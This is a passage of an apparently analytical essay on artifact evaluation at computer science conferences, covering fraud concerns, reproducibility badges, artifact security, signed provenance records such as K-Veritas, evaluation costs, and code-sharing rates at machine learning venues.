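One member of the audience asked whether computer science had enough fraud to justify checking every paper. Most people thought not, and the report quotes the view that "there is no reason for the AECs to be the police". They accepted that some authors might be sloppy, but felt the current procedure was a laborious way to deal with that.

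Keita and Homan are more worried about fraud. They cite a study by Shepperd and Yousefi in which computer science accounted for 2,816 of the 33,955 entries in the Retraction Watch database, or about 8%. For 56% of the retracted computer science papers, the notice gave little or no reason, compared with 26% in other disciplines. The public record is too poor to support much confidence that fraud is rare, though these figures don't show that it is common, since journals also retract papers for honest mistakes. Verification is worthwhile even if fraud is rare, because leakage is usually an honest mistake and misleads readers just as badly.

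The HotOS participants also agreed that evaluators should check whether an artifact provides what the paper promised, including its overall claims as well as its numbers. This aim is closer to verification than their other views suggest. If a program-analysis tool could not handle recursive calls, for example, the authors would have to say so in the paper. De Viti and colleagues expect such a check to push authors towards more precise claims.

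D'Elia and colleagues take the opposite position, that the goal of evaluation is to ensure that published results are accurate. But they think conferences should eventually require only available and working artifacts for academic papers. They consider reproducibility too elusive, and unrealistic as a general requirement.

CHES, a conference on cryptographic hardware, dropped its Reproduced badge in 2025. The organisers gave no public reason, but one blogger suspects that expensive and custom-made equipment made reproduction too hard. CHES now asks evaluators to imagine a new graduate student in 2030 whose supervisor wants the artifact to do something slightly different.

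Hermann, Winter and Siegmund (2023), in *Community Expectations for Research Artifacts and Evaluation Processes*, summarise a survey of evaluators' views that they first published in 2020. They wrote to everyone who had served on the AECs of major software engineering and programming-language conferences between 2011 and 2019. They contacted more than 1,000 people and received more than 250 replies, according to Chemnitz University of Technology's *How Science Becomes Even More Transparent*. That is a good response for such a survey, though people who care about artifacts were probably more likely to answer.

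The abstract of the 2020 paper calls replicability the most important purpose of artifact evaluation, but reports that people use the word inconsistently and that there is no consensus on how good an artifact must be to pass. Siegmund told the university that many expectations exist only in the minds of evaluators, chairs and authors. Hermann said opinions differed on whether researchers publish artifacts only for transparency or also for others to build on.

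A locked container with one script that prints the paper's main table is ideal for checking that table, but a researcher who wants to apply the method to new data would rather have readable code and good documentation. The blogger complains that authors have limited time, and that those who want the Reproduced badge use it to build the locked container.

### Artifacts that are unsafe to reuse

Evaluators also rarely check whether an artifact is secure, which matters most to people who reuse it. In *On the Security of Research Artifacts*, Rani and Rossow (2026) looked for insecure code in 1,388 artifacts from leading security conferences. They ran two automated scanners, one for risky coding patterns and one for packages with known vulnerabilities, and got 132,431 distinct warnings.

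Such scanners raise many false alarms, so Rani and Rossow took the 50 types of warning that appeared in the most artifacts and examined five examples of each by hand. Of these 250 warnings, 138 were false alarms. Another 102 concerned risky code that, as far as they could establish, no untrusted input could reach in normal use. They found a plausible danger to people who reuse the artifact in only ten, or 4%. Insecure patterns are common, but most of them are reasons to tidy the code rather than urgent threats. The 4% is a share of warnings, so it can't be used to estimate how many artifacts are dangerous.

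In one of the dangerous cases, a verification tool saved data in Python's pickle format, which can run hidden code when someone opens the file. The tool opened a saved file before checking that it was the right one, so an attacker could publish an ordinary-looking benchmark with a doctored file beside it and run code on the computer of anyone who used the benchmark. PyTorch also uses pickle to load files, so evaluators who open a stranger's checkpoint can face the same risk.

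### Signed records of the original run

Even a perfect reproduction leaves open whether the run that the authors describe produced the numbers in their paper. Keita and Homan point out that authors could submit working code that gives plausible results while reporting numbers from a different, more favourable run. They want conferences to require a provenance record that ties each reported number to a particular computation and that the author cannot later alter or deny. They call this property experiment nonrepudiation, and they list six requirements for any system that provides it:

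- Passivity: the program that observes the run must not change the computation.
- Data blindness: the observer must never read the dataset, though it may record the dataset's size.
- Execution-binding: the record must link the numbers to the run that produced them, with hardware activity that fits the work described.
- Tamper-evidence: a change to any part of the record, even one character, must make its signature invalid.
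- Author-key separation: an independent service must hold the key that signs records, so that authors cannot sign their own.
- Independent verifiability: anyone must be able to check the record without trusting the author.

Keita and Homan built K-Veritas to show that this is possible. An author types "kveritas run" before the usual command, without changing any code. K-Veritas hashes the source files before and after the run, captures everything the script prints and picks out the reported metrics. It also measures processor, memory and graphics card use every second. At the end, it reduces the whole session to a single hash and sends only that to the signing service. The service signs the hash, and the author receives a signed report and an archive of the source code.

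K-Veritas also registers every run with the service when the run ends, including failed and interrupted ones. The report lists how many runs took place and how many the author kept, which makes it harder to secretly repeat an experiment until it produces a good result.

Keita and Homan express the guarantee as a probability. Let R be the record of what the observer saw, and let R* be a record, with signature σ*, that a cheating author presents instead. Then

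Pr[Verify(R*, σ*) = 1 and R* ≠ R] ≤ ε_sig + ε_hash

Here ε_sig is the chance of forging a signature and ε_hash is the chance of finding two records with the same hash. Both are practically zero, so an author has almost no chance of passing off an altered record. But the formula takes R as given, so it offers no protection if the author deceived the observer in the first place.

K-Veritas's public registry held 43 records when Keita and Homan wrote their paper. One covers a training run of 2 hours and 23 minutes for a language model with 15 million parameters, during which the graphics card reached 99% of its capacity. Another, for the official code of a research paper, covers an evaluation that took 1.8 seconds and shows no measurable use of the processor or graphics card. Both records have valid signatures, but the second carries a warning that there is too little hardware data to judge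 whether real work took place. The same problem would come up often in language model research, where the last step may be a short script that scores saved answers.

Keita and Homan acknowledge that K-Veritas cannot stop authors from running experiments outside it and recording only the one that worked. They also acknowledge that a modified operating system can feed it false measurements and that anyone who stole the signing key could sign anything. The service cannot inspect the data behind the hash it signs, so it relies on the copy of K-Veritas on the author's computer. The paper's list of attacks does not include an author modifying that copy.

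An author could also write a script that keeps the graphics card busy and then prints invented numbers. Keita and Homan reply that this takes most of the work of real research. That seems too optimistic, since an unrelated job could keep the card busy overnight with little effort. A better defence is that others could find the script in the source archive, but K-Veritas allows authors to withhold files and include only their hashes.

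A more basic limit is that the badge does not check experimental design. Keita and Homan acknowledge that a poorly controlled experiment remains poor even when its numbers are genuine, and an experiment with data leakage would still get a valid signature.

A signed record also adds little when evaluators have reproduced the result themselves, because it hardly matters which of the authors' runs produced the published figure. It is most useful when nobody can afford to repeat the run, as with training a large model. Keita and Homan would begin with an optional badge and eventually require records for all empirical papers, which they expect to take three to eight years. Because a single signing service would have a lot of power over whose results count, they want several independent ones, and they would let conferences accept papers without a record until the requirement takes effect.

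### Checking logs and recomputing scores

Hicsonmez and colleagues propose a lighter check that doesn't require a signing service or the release of training code. Authors would submit their paper with the logs of their main experiments, the model's output files, and the script that scores them. Reviewers would compare the logs with the paper, and at least one would rerun the scoring. In a test with five reviewers, this took between five minutes and an hour, depending on the script.

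Reviewers would rate the logs as consistent with the paper, inconclusive, inconsistent or unavailable, and rate the recomputed scores on a similar scale. The conference would publish the ratings and count them towards its decision on whether to accept the paper. Authors who could not supply the files, for example because their data are private, would have to explain why.

The artifact for the deception paper would include the model's answers and the scoring script. A reviewer could recompute the score and read some of the answers to see whether the script had labelled them sensibly. That would be an advantage over a signed record, which nobody has to read critically.

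The weakness is that the authors supply the files. Hicsonmez and colleagues accept that someone could forge the outputs, and that logs do not fully rule out leakage or a manipulated dataset. A program could also recognise each test item by its identifier and look up the right answer, and the logs might still look normal.

The two proposals would work better together. If a tool like K-Veritas signed the output file as the model produced it, a reviewer who rescored that file would have better grounds to believe that the answers came from the model. The test questions could still be badly chosen, and someone would have to test the model with different ones to find out.

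## What does it cost, and who pays?

Artifact evaluation takes evaluators' hours, authors' time to package the artifact, computing, and weeks in the conference calendar. Doctoral students do most of the evaluating and packaging. Conferences publish how many people sit on their committees but seldom how long the work takes. There are a few measurements of evaluators' hours and almost none of authors' time or computing.

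### Evaluators' hours

The best figure for reviewers' time comes from SC, a large supercomputing conference. *Expanding the Scope of Artifact Evaluation at HPC Conferences* (Malik, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2022) describes its 2021 evaluation, in which 48 committee members handled artifacts from 69 papers. Members who answered a survey afterwards had spent an average of 13 hours on each artifact, with answers ranging from 0 to 30, but only 14 answered, so the average is rough. Each member had three or four artifacts, so the work took 40 to 50 hours in total. The chairs had planned for 20 hours per artifact, yet 71% of respondents would have preferred only two artifacts.

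Other figures are estimates that chairs give volunteers. NDSS's *Call for AEC Members* for 2027 estimates 10 to 15 hours per review and asks for five reviews over two rounds, or 50 to 75 hours in total. *For Reviewers*, from the computer architecture and systems conference ASPLOS, estimates 10 to 15 hours for two or three artifacts together, or about five hours each. Nothing suggests that ASPLOS artifacts are two or three times easier to evaluate, and chairs who need volunteers have a reason to guess low.

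*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) reports that the shortest full evaluations in its study of interpretability research took an average of 2.2 hours. Evaluating code repositories written by people, which are closer to what a conference would receive, often took more than 3.35 hours. Three of the study's authors did the evaluations using a fixed list of questions.

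Conference evaluators also have to correspond with authors and each other. EuroSys (2022) reports that 65 evaluators wrote 116 reviews and about 1,000 comments for 33 artifacts, about 120,000 words in all. That is about 30 comments and 3,600 words per artifact. The SC committee and authors exchanged 879 comments, 50 of them about one paper.

Committees are large because chairs try to keep each person's share small. Pirelli advises future chairs to find four evaluators per artifact, so that three remain if one drops out, and to give nobody more than two full evaluations. In his experience, a heavier load leads to poor reviews or overworked evaluators. Under these rules, a committee needs twice as many members as artifacts. The 2011 committee managed with two reviewers per artifact, according to Krishnamurthi.

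EuroSys committees averaged 64 members between 2021 and 2025, and each artifact received three reviews on average. The systems conferences OSDI and USENIX ATC shared 118 reviewers in 2022 (Kalia, Yadwadkar and Zhang, 2022). D'Elia and colleagues, who ran the EuroSys 2025 evaluation, explain that their committee grew to 98 members because an astonishing number of people volunteered. There were far more reviewers than artifacts, so half the committee served in each of the year's two rounds. *Agent-Based Software Artifact Evaluation* (2026) nonetheless cites the committee's size as a sign that the practice is becoming unsustainable.

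That surplus also seems at odds with *Report on Challenges of Practical Reproducibility for Systems and HPC Computer Science* (Keahey, Richardson and colleagues, 2025), a workshop summary that calls evaluators exceptionally difficult to recruit. One workshop participant estimated that reviewing one artifact can take longer than reviewing six papers. EuroSys may be more attractive to students than smaller conferences, so a new venue shouldn't count on the same response.

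### Authors' time

None of these chairs' reports or surveys measures how long authors spend on packaging. De Viti and colleagues report that participants in the HotOS discussion thought students might spend months on it and learn little. In 2024, OSDI and USENIX ATC gave authors 12 days between acceptance and the artifact deadline, and SC gave them 14, so spending months must be unusual for anyone who starts after acceptance. Guilloteau, Poquet and colleagues (2024) observe in *Artifact Evaluations as Authors and Reviewers* that most authors create an artifact only for the evaluation, so many probably rush to assemble the package in about two weeks and repair it afterwards.

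*Understanding and Improving Artifact Sharing in Software Engineering Research* (Timperley, Herckis and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 153 authors of software engineering papers. Some said the time would be better spent on the next paper. One said that extra work on the main publication has a clear benefit, while the benefit of releasing an artifact is hard to quantify. Others worried that a competitor would use their code first, that someone would find a mistake, or that they would have to maintain the software for years. The analysis doesn't count how many people made each complaint. At EuroSys 2022, 12 of the 45 accepted papers had no artifact submitted. The authors who gave a reason said they lacked the time or were not allowed to share their material.

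Authors get the same badge whether packaging the artifact took a day or a month. *Rethinking Artifact Evaluation for Software Engineering in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) describes the benefits to authors as often indirect, which leaves them with more reason to polish the paper than the evidence behind it. Guilloteau and colleagues add that authors can revise a rejected paper and send it elsewhere, but cannot try again for a badge their artifact missed.

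Authors may gain readers by releasing code. Hicsonmez and colleagues found that, at five leading machine learning and computer vision conferences, papers with public code averaged more than twice as many citations as papers without it. They stress that this is a correlation, and better-known groups may be more likely to release code. Winter and colleagues found almost no citation advantage for evaluated artifacts, so any gain probably comes from the release rather than the badge.

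A conference can reduce the rush by asking for artifacts earlier, but then more authors have to prepare them. SC received more than 300 papers in 2021 and accepted 99. If it had required a finished artifact with every submission, authors would have prepared about three for each paper it published. They could reuse some of that work when resubmitting rejected papers elsewhere, though authors often change their experiments in response to reviews.

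### Computing

When an evaluator's own computer is not powerful enough, systems conferences rely on CloudLab and Chameleon, two academic clouds that researchers can use for free. These clouds let EuroSys 2022 avoid paying for any commercial cloud service.

Evaluators have to wait for free machines. Keahey and colleagues report that access to the most popular ones can take a few weeks, and Guilloteau and colleagues warn that the wait can outlast the review period. Few authors design their artifacts for the clouds that provide these machines. Guilloteau and colleagues found that only about 5% did so in their sample of 2023 conference papers, and about 9% at SC in 2024. In the SC survey, evaluators reported that they could not find adequate hardware 57% of the time.

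Graphics processors (GPUs) are the worst bottleneck. D'Elia and colleagues describe strong competition for them within research groups and on clouds. Authors usually respond by lending their own machines, which shifts the cost to them. But some universities forbid outside access, and export controls can limit which evaluators may log in.

The artifact evaluation chairs of SOSP 2023, another systems conference, expected trouble with hardware and still underestimated it, as they recount in SIGOPS's *Lessons Learned from Chairing the Artifact Evaluation at SOSP 2023* (2023). In one case, they found three reviewers on the committee with the right equipment. The authors then built a simulation so that the other reviewers could at least check that the software worked.

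None of the chairs' reports gives total computing time. The closest figure is for the 2023 study by Olszewski and colleagues, which took about 10,000 processor-hours and 8 person-years, according to Keahey and colleagues. Computing time averaged about 34 processor-hours for each of the 298 papers with code, and would have been far higher without the ten-hour limit on training.

### The calendar

Most conferences evaluate artifacts after they accept papers and before final versions are due, so that the badges can appear in print. At EuroSys, the time from artifact submission to decision has ranged from 18 to 60 days, with 60 in the first round of 2021 and about 20 in both rounds of 2025. OSDI and USENIX ATC allowed 16 days in 2024. MLSys, a conference on computer systems for machine learning, asked evaluators to keep a month free in 2026, according to its *Call for Artifact Evaluations*.

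Twenty days is enough for 13 hours of work if nothing goes wrong, but not if the evaluator waits two weeks for a GPU, finds a missing file and has to start again. Although the early check is supposed to catch such problems, Kalia and colleagues found that evaluators still ran into technical obstacles after it. They recommend a longer early phase.

D'Elia and colleagues suggest that conferences tell authors to start packaging once their paper survives the first round of review, so that evaluators could begin the day after acceptance. Many of those papers will still be rejected, so some authors would sensibly wait for the final decision. D'Elia and colleagues see only one lasting solution, which is to separate the evaluation from the deadline for final papers, as USENIX Security has done for its Functional and Reproduced badges. EuroSys's 2022 chairs even considered letting authors apply after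 the conference.

### New evaluators and new chairs

Few evaluators come back. Only 11 members of the 2024 EuroSys committee served again in 2025, and between four and six returned in earlier years. At SOSP 2023, 44 of the 88 reviewers were new. Some newcomers struggled with the reviewing website. Others objected to a paper's methods, which the committee is not meant to judge, or questioned results because of minor differences.

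Conferences therefore have to train most of the committee every year. SC held two webinars for reviewers and a third for reviewers and authors together, and more than 92% of survey respondents found them helpful. The Alan Turing Institute's *Guidelines for Reviewers*, written for evaluators of climate data science, schedules a two-hour session before anyone opens an artifact.

Chairs change almost as often. At EuroSys and many other conferences, they serve for a single edition. D'Elia and colleagues say that new chairs get broad advice from their predecessors but no written record of the awkward cases. Much of the job is administration. The SOSP chairs kept a list of 34 tasks, and Pirelli's guide for chairs covers recruiting evaluators, applying for cloud accounts, setting up the submission site and following up with people who have stopped replying. At SC, permission to use supercomputers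 belongs to the individual chair, so each successor has to apply again.

NDSS and USENIX Security appoint artifact evaluation chairs for two years with overlapping terms, so a junior chair spends a year learning from a senior one. This preserves knowledge but doubles the time each chair must commit. D'Elia and colleagues say that at larger conferences only the general and programme chairs have more to do than these chairs, and fewer people will accept the job for two years. They propose a permanent steering committee to maintain the guides and keep statistics. Chairs' hours are missing from all these reports, so any budget based on reviews alone is too low.

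### Lighter checks

SC also tested a procedure that took less work. Before SC accepted any papers, two committee members read the description of each paper's artifact, without running anything. Three-quarters of the survey respondents spent 5 to 16 hours on seven or eight descriptions, or roughly one to two hours each. Committee members first rated 101 descriptions inadequate. After they discussed the problems with authors, only seven were still inadequate when the committee reported to the paper reviewers.

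That is a large improvement for the money, but only in documentation. The form covered hardware, software and links to code. Malik and colleagues admit that it left out which claims the artifact supports and how to get from those claims to results.

Rescoring a model's saved outputs, as Hicsonmez and colleagues propose, takes reviewers even less time, about 5 minutes for a short script and 45 to 60 for a longer one. Authors also have little extra work because they mostly reuse code they have already written. Nobody needs a GPU because the reviewer never runs the model.

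### An illustrative budget

Suppose a conference accepts 60 papers and 58% of the authors take part, the EuroSys average. That gives about 35 artifacts and, at three reviews each, 105 reviews. The total hours evaluators spend depend almost entirely on which estimate of hours per review the organisers believe.

| Hours per review | Basis | Total for 105 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | Average in Bai and colleagues' study | about 230 hours |
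| 5 | ASPLOS's estimate for volunteers | 525 hours |
| 10 | Lower end of NDSS's estimate | 1,050 hours |
| 13 | SC survey average | 1,365 hours |

The lowest estimate in the table is probably too optimistic for a real committee because it allows little time for correspondence and repairs. If each evaluator did two reviews, the conference would need 53 evaluators, and a two-hour training session would add 106 hours. If authors needed one 40-hour week to package each artifact, which is only a guess, packaging would take 1,400 hours. That is more than the evaluators' review time in any row, but slightly less than review and training time combined in the last row. One reviewer per paper could rescore saved outputs for all 60 papers in a total of 5 to 60 hours.

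The computing bill depends on whether evaluators re-evaluate a released checkpoint or retrain the model. By a common rule of thumb, running a language model takes 2*NE* arithmetic operations and training it takes 6*NT*, where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model), *E* is the number of tokens (pieces of words) processed in the test, and *T* is the number processed in training. Retraining therefore takes 3*T*/*E* times as much computing as re-evaluation, whatever the size of the model.

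Testing a model with 7 billion parameters on 10,000 questions takes about 23 minutes on a GPU that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second, if each question and its answer total 1,000 tokens. Fine-tuning the model, which means training it further, takes about 12 hours on the same GPU with 100 million tokens. Training it from scratch on 2 trillion tokens would take that GPU about 27 years.

If all three evaluators of each of the 35 artifacts repeated such a test, they would need about 41 GPU-hours in total, while repeating the fine-tuning would take about 1,200. These figures are idealised because models use a GPU less efficiently when generating text than when training, and most papers test several models or repeat their runs. Even if re-evaluation took ten times longer, it would still need much less GPU time than fine-tuning.

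Guilloteau and colleagues question whether several reviewers should repeat an energy-intensive experiment. If one evaluator did the fine-tuning and the other two inspected the code and outputs, the conference would need about 400 GPU-hours instead of 1,200. It would lose some protection against one evaluator's mistakes, but running the same script three times does little more to reveal a fault in it than running it once.

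### What do conferences get in return?

Conferences advertise training for students more than any other benefit. USENIX Security's *Call for AEC Members* offers evaluators mentoring, public credit and a chance at an award. MLSys welcomes even first-year doctoral students, and Pirelli advises chairs not to select only experienced people, because evaluation partly serves to bring newcomers into research. The HotOS participants, however, thought that students learn little for the time they spend evaluating artifacts.

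The evidence on both costs and benefits relies on impressions. EuroSys's evaluators found the workload reasonable in 2022, and Malik and colleagues call the cost of the SC evaluation reasonable, based on a survey that most of the committee did not answer. None of these conferences tested whether evaluators became better at writing or checking research code. The rush of volunteers at EuroSys in 2025 shows that students expect to gain something, but that could be a line on a CV rather than better skills.

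The benefits to other researchers are also hard to measure. In a survey of people who attended SC between 2017 and 2019, 35% said they had used information from papers' artifact appendices. But Keahey and colleagues believe that people rarely reproduce artifacts after the evaluation ends, partly because digital libraries index papers but not their artifacts. At EuroSys, a few artifacts get most of the downloads.

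A rarely used artifact can still be valuable if someone needs it badly. One author whom Timperley and colleagues surveyed knew of whole research areas that had died because the early work had no artifacts and rebuilding it took too much work. Download counts would not measure that kind of loss.

Corrected errors, like those at EuroSys in 2022, may be the most important benefit, but the conference did not report how many hours it took to find them. If a conference recorded the time spent on each artifact and every correction that followed, it could calculate the hours spent per corrected error and compare that with the time a lighter check takes.

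## What have machine learning venues done instead?

Much of the published research on alignment and interpretability appears at machine learning conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. These conferences encourage authors to share code, but they don't appoint anyone to run it. Hicsonmez and colleagues report that reviewers at NeurIPS and ICLR are welcome to read submitted code but don't have to. ICML tells authors that it will consider whether code is available, but it lets reviewers decide whether to open the supplementary material. Reviewers who look at code mostly browse it for details missing from the paper.

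Readers of an alignment paper therefore rely mainly on what its authors chose to disclose. Since 2018, machine learning venues have tried to improve that disclosure with checklists and code policies, and have encouraged volunteers to test published results.

### The NeurIPS 2019 programme

In 2019, NeurIPS introduced a code policy, a compulsory checklist and a challenge in which volunteers tried to reproduce accepted papers. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre et al., 2020) describes the results of all three.

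Under the code policy, NeurIPS expected but did not require code for accepted papers that presented experiments with a new algorithm. Authors had until the deadline for final versions to provide it. Some researchers objected that their data were confidential or their software proprietary, or that hardly anyone could afford to repeat the largest experiments. Others preferred a fresh implementation, which would not repeat mistakes in the authors' code. Pineau and colleagues accept this last point but reply that a result is much easier to verify with the original code.

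The share of accepted papers with code rose from less than 50% in 2018 to 74.4% in 2019. Authors from companies often held their code back at submission and released it after acceptance.

In a survey at the end of the review period, reviewers reported 5,298 times that authors had provided code. They had looked at it in 2,255 of those cases (43%) and found it useful in 1,315. Where there was no code, reviewers said 3,881 times that they would have liked some.

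Authors had to complete the checklist when they submitted a paper and again with the final version, answering "yes", "no" or "not applicable" to each question. They said that 97% of submissions clearly described the mathematical setting, algorithm or model, and that 87% clearly defined the measures used to report results. They said error bars did not apply to 36% of submissions, although only 9% gave theory as their main subject.

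Reviewers' reports provide a rough check on one of the answers. For about 40% of submissions, authors said they had supplied code, and at least one reviewer confirmed this for 71.5% of those papers. For the other 28.5%, roughly 770 papers, no reviewer reported seeing any code. Some reviewers may have overlooked it, so the share of false answers may be lower, but 28.5% is high enough to cast doubt on the other answers. Pineau and colleagues list the accuracy of the answers as an open question.

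For many of the questions, papers whose authors answered "yes" had a higher acceptance rate. Better papers may justify more "yes" answers. Even so, authors who know about the pattern have a reason to answer "yes" to questions whose answers nobody verifies.

Thirty-four percent of reviewers found the checklist answers useful for judging a paper. Pineau and colleagues are encouraged by this and by the rise in code sharing, but acknowledge having no conclusive evidence that the programme improved the papers.

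NeurIPS still requires a checklist, on which authors confirm that they have disclosed training details, error bars and computing resources. Keita and Homan object that someone who invented their results could answer "yes" to everything. They also describe a trial at NeurIPS 2024 by Goldberg and colleagues, in which a language model helped authors compare their checklist answers with the text of the paper. This can catch honest omissions, such as forgotten error bars, but it can't verify that the error bars came from real runs or that the released code does what the authors describe.

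CVPR, a computer vision conference, began accepting training logs in 2026. Hicsonmez and colleagues, who want reviewers to use such logs to verify results, explain that CVPR's aim is to track how much computing researchers use.

### Volunteers who repeat the work

*A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) reports the largest one-person attempt to test machine learning papers, which was unconnected to any conference. Raff tried to program the methods of 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017, excluding any paper whose code he had seen before he succeeded. In ACM's current terms this is replication, although he calls it independent reproducibility.

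Raff generally counted a paper as a success if his own code confirmed at least 75% of its claims. For very large speed-ups, he accepted any result within the same order of magnitude. By these rules he succeeded with 162 papers, or 63.5% of those he tried. One of them took him four and a half years, on and off.

Raff wrote to authors about 50 of the papers. He succeeded with 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied, but only one of the 24 whose authors didn't. The gap is so wide that the replies probably helped, which is a point in favour of letting evaluators and authors talk during artifact evaluation. Other explanations could account for part of the gap, though. Pineau and colleagues suggest that authors who knew their results would hold up may have been more willing to answer. Raff also seems to have written mostly about papers that were giving him trouble, since he succeeded with 46%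 of the papers whose authors he contacted and 68% of the other 205.

Papers whose authors had released code were not significantly easier to replicate from the text alone. Papers that specified their hyperparameters (the settings researchers choose before training) were easier to replicate, which supports asking about them on the NeurIPS checklist. Raff never succeeded with a paper that needed a computing cluster, even though he had access to one. He rarely suspected that a result was false, and more often thought the authors had left out a step or a setting, or explained something unclearly.

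These results come from one person, who chose papers that interested him and included none published after 2017. They are weak evidence of how often a paper on large language models would replicate today, though his failures to reproduce papers that needed a cluster are a bad sign.

The ML Reproducibility Challenge spreads this kind of work over many people. It began with papers submitted to ICLR 2018, and most of the participants were students doing the final project of a graduate course. For NeurIPS 2019, people from 73 institutions signed up to test 173 of the 1,427 accepted papers, or about 12%. They could use the authors' code where it existed and contact the authors. The organisers reviewed 84 reports, which covered at most 6% of the accepted papers. They posted the reports online and published a small selection in the journal *ReScience*.

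Pineau and colleagues give no overall success rate because they found most reports too nuanced to reduce to a score. That is fair to the researchers whose papers were examined, but it means nobody can compare the challenge's results with the badge figures from EuroSys or NDSS.

Volunteers choose which papers to reproduce in the challenge, so authors can't avoid scrutiny by not applying, as they can in ordinary artifact evaluation. But students who must finish within a term will probably choose experiments they have the time and resources to run. The NeurIPS challenge also started after the deadline for final papers, too late for a report to affect acceptance or prompt a correction before publication. In 2020, the organisers extended the challenge to other leading conferences, including ICML and ICLR.

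The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* (JAIR) lets volunteers publish their reproductions. Hicsonmez and colleagues describe a track for papers that present a public implementation of an earlier JAIR paper and test whether its results hold. JAIR also has a checklist and structured abstracts, and awards badges to papers with public data, public code or an independent reproduction. A published report is a much better reward than the line on a CV that most evaluators get, but the track still depends on researchers who are willing to spend months on another team's method.

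ICPR, a pattern recognition conference, comes closer to artifact evaluation. Since 2016, researchers with accepted papers have been able to apply for a reproducible research badge. Specially appointed reviewers assess the submissions, and the reproducibility chairs also review them. The reviewers set their own criteria, so two papers with this badge may have met quite different standards.

### Code and weights since 2021

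To find out how many authors now share their work, Hicsonmez and colleagues examined 55,377 papers accepted between 2021 and 2025 at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and two computer vision conferences, CVPR and ICCV. They extracted the web links from each paper and used a small language model to pick the one most likely to lead to the authors' code. They then downloaded the repository and, without running its code, used the model to check its files for training code, test code and model weights. They refined the model's instructions until its answers matched a human analysis of 100 papers. They expect the remaining errors to overstate sharing slightly.

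The table gives the share of accepted papers with each kind of material at the 2025 conferences and the editions before them, calculated from the team's counts. "Any code" means training code, test code or both.

| Conference | Any code | Training code | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS, 2024 to 2025 | 50.9% to 49.3% | 47.1% to 36.4% | 21.0% to 16.7% |
| ICML, 2024 to 2025 | 43.7% to 44.5% | 40.2% to 39.4% | 15.6% to 15.9% |
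| ICLR, 2024 to 2025 | 52.2% to 51.3% | 48.6% to 45.2% | 21.6% to 21.9% |
| CVPR, 2024 to 2025 | 46.2% to 44.1% | 43.2% to 38.7% | 29.2% to 26.0% |
| ICCV, 2023 to 2025 | 47.9% to 41.0% | 46.0% to 35.0% | 30.0% to 25.4% |

Hicsonmez and colleagues' counts only partly support their description of a marked decline in code sharing at all five conferences in 2025. Training code became less common at all five, though by less than one percentage point at ICML. The share of papers with any code rose slightly at ICML and barely changed at ICLR. Weights became slightly more common at ICML and ICLR and less common at the other three.

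The NeurIPS figures for 2025 also look odd. The counts are 1,927 papers with training code, 2,079 with test code and 2,608 with at least one of the two, which would mean that only 54% of the papers with code had both kinds, compared with 85% a year earlier. Either authors' habits changed abruptly or one of the counts is wrong. The language model picked out a likely code link in 96% of the NeurIPS 2025 papers, but the team could not download a repository from 41% of those links, up from 25% in 2024. If the model chose the wrong link more often in 2025, it would have missed code that authors had released.

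Timing may explain some of the decline too. Authors often publish their code months after the paper, and the team was collecting citation counts in January 2026, only weeks after NeurIPS 2025. If the team downloaded the repositories at around the same time, some authors may have since added code to repositories that were empty then. Other repositories will probably stay empty, since the team also found some whose "code coming soon" notices were more than a year old.

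Code sharing seems to have stopped growing, and about half of the papers at these conferences have no public code. Papers with public code are cited more, though this is only a correlation, and it has evidently not led the other authors to share their code.

These figures are well below the 74.4% that NeurIPS reported for 2019. Using the same method, Hicsonmez and colleagues found code for only 38% of NeurIPS 2021 papers. Much of the difference is probably due to measurement, because the 2019 figure appears to rest on what authors reported, while they counted only repositories that they could download and that contained code. They also mention another team that searched only the abstracts of 2024 papers from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS and found code for 20%.

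The figures for model weights may matter most for alignment research. In 2025, about 18% of the papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR came with weights. Some of the others had none to release because they involved no training. For the rest, an evaluator would have to ask the authors for the weights or retrain the model to check the results.

Companies that won't publish everything often release the weights and the code to run the model, but not the training code. Hicsonmez and colleagues say this compromise is usually accepted. It lets others re-evaluate the model but not retrain it with the company's code.

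### Evaluation at MLSys and ACM CAIS

Two conferences at the edge of the field do evaluate artifacts. MLSys, which covers computer systems for machine learning, has a separate committee that awards the usual three badges. Participation is optional and doesn't affect whether a paper gets in. For 2026, artifacts for accepted papers were due by 8 March, and results came out on 16 April. The organisers also planned a few awards for outstanding artifacts.

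MLSys accepts models and experimental results as well as code and data, which is most of what an alignment paper would need to supply. But its papers are mostly about training and running models efficiently, so evaluators used to measuring speed and memory may have little practice in judging whether a model's answers are deceptive.

The ACM Conference on AI and Agentic Systems (ACM CAIS) is closer to alignment in subject. It covers systems built from several AI components, including agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. Its *Call for Papers* includes alignment and safety in autonomous agents among the topics. The conference evaluated artifacts for its first meeting, in May 2026.

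ACM CAIS follows the voluntary procedure used at EuroSys, but its schedule was tight. Authors had to submit by 24 April, and it announced the decisions 17 days later, on 11 May. It asked each evaluator to review only one or two artifacts.

ACM CAIS's *Badges* lets authors apply for three combinations of badges. Most authors should apply for all three badges, which are Available, Functional and Reproduced. Those with datasets, or with software that needs an environment they can't share, can apply for Available and Functional. Those who can't make their artifact public can apply for Functional and Reproduced. Authors can't apply for Available alone, so they can't earn a badge just by uploading files that nobody has tried.

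The requirements for each badge are more specific than ACM's general definitions:

- **Available:** besides using a permanent archive, authors must choose a licence that lets others compare and extend the work, and include a README that refers to the paper.
- **Functional:** authors must supply all the relevant code and data, with nothing obsolete or unrelated, and keep their changes to existing code separate from the original. They must also document how they altered any raw data and say how much time and disk space each kind of experiment needs.
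- **Reproduced:** authors must provide a single script for each experiment, and another that presents the output much as it appears in the paper. They must document the scripts well enough for others to confirm that they correspond to the paper's claims, because the right output is not sufficient by itself.

The rule about documented scripts helps against mismatches between a paper and its artifact because it gives evaluators a reason to compare the code with the text. But authors still decide which claims to list in the artifact appendix, and ACM CAIS's *Artifact Packaging* limits that appendix to two pages.

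ACM CAIS also wants evaluation and reuse to take no more than a few minutes of active work, unless a problem needs serious debugging. Evaluators at SC reported spending far longer, 13 hours per artifact, though "active" work presumably excludes the time experiments take to run. A few minutes is enough to start a script and look at a table, but not to read the code behind the script, which the conference's rule on documentation seems to call for.

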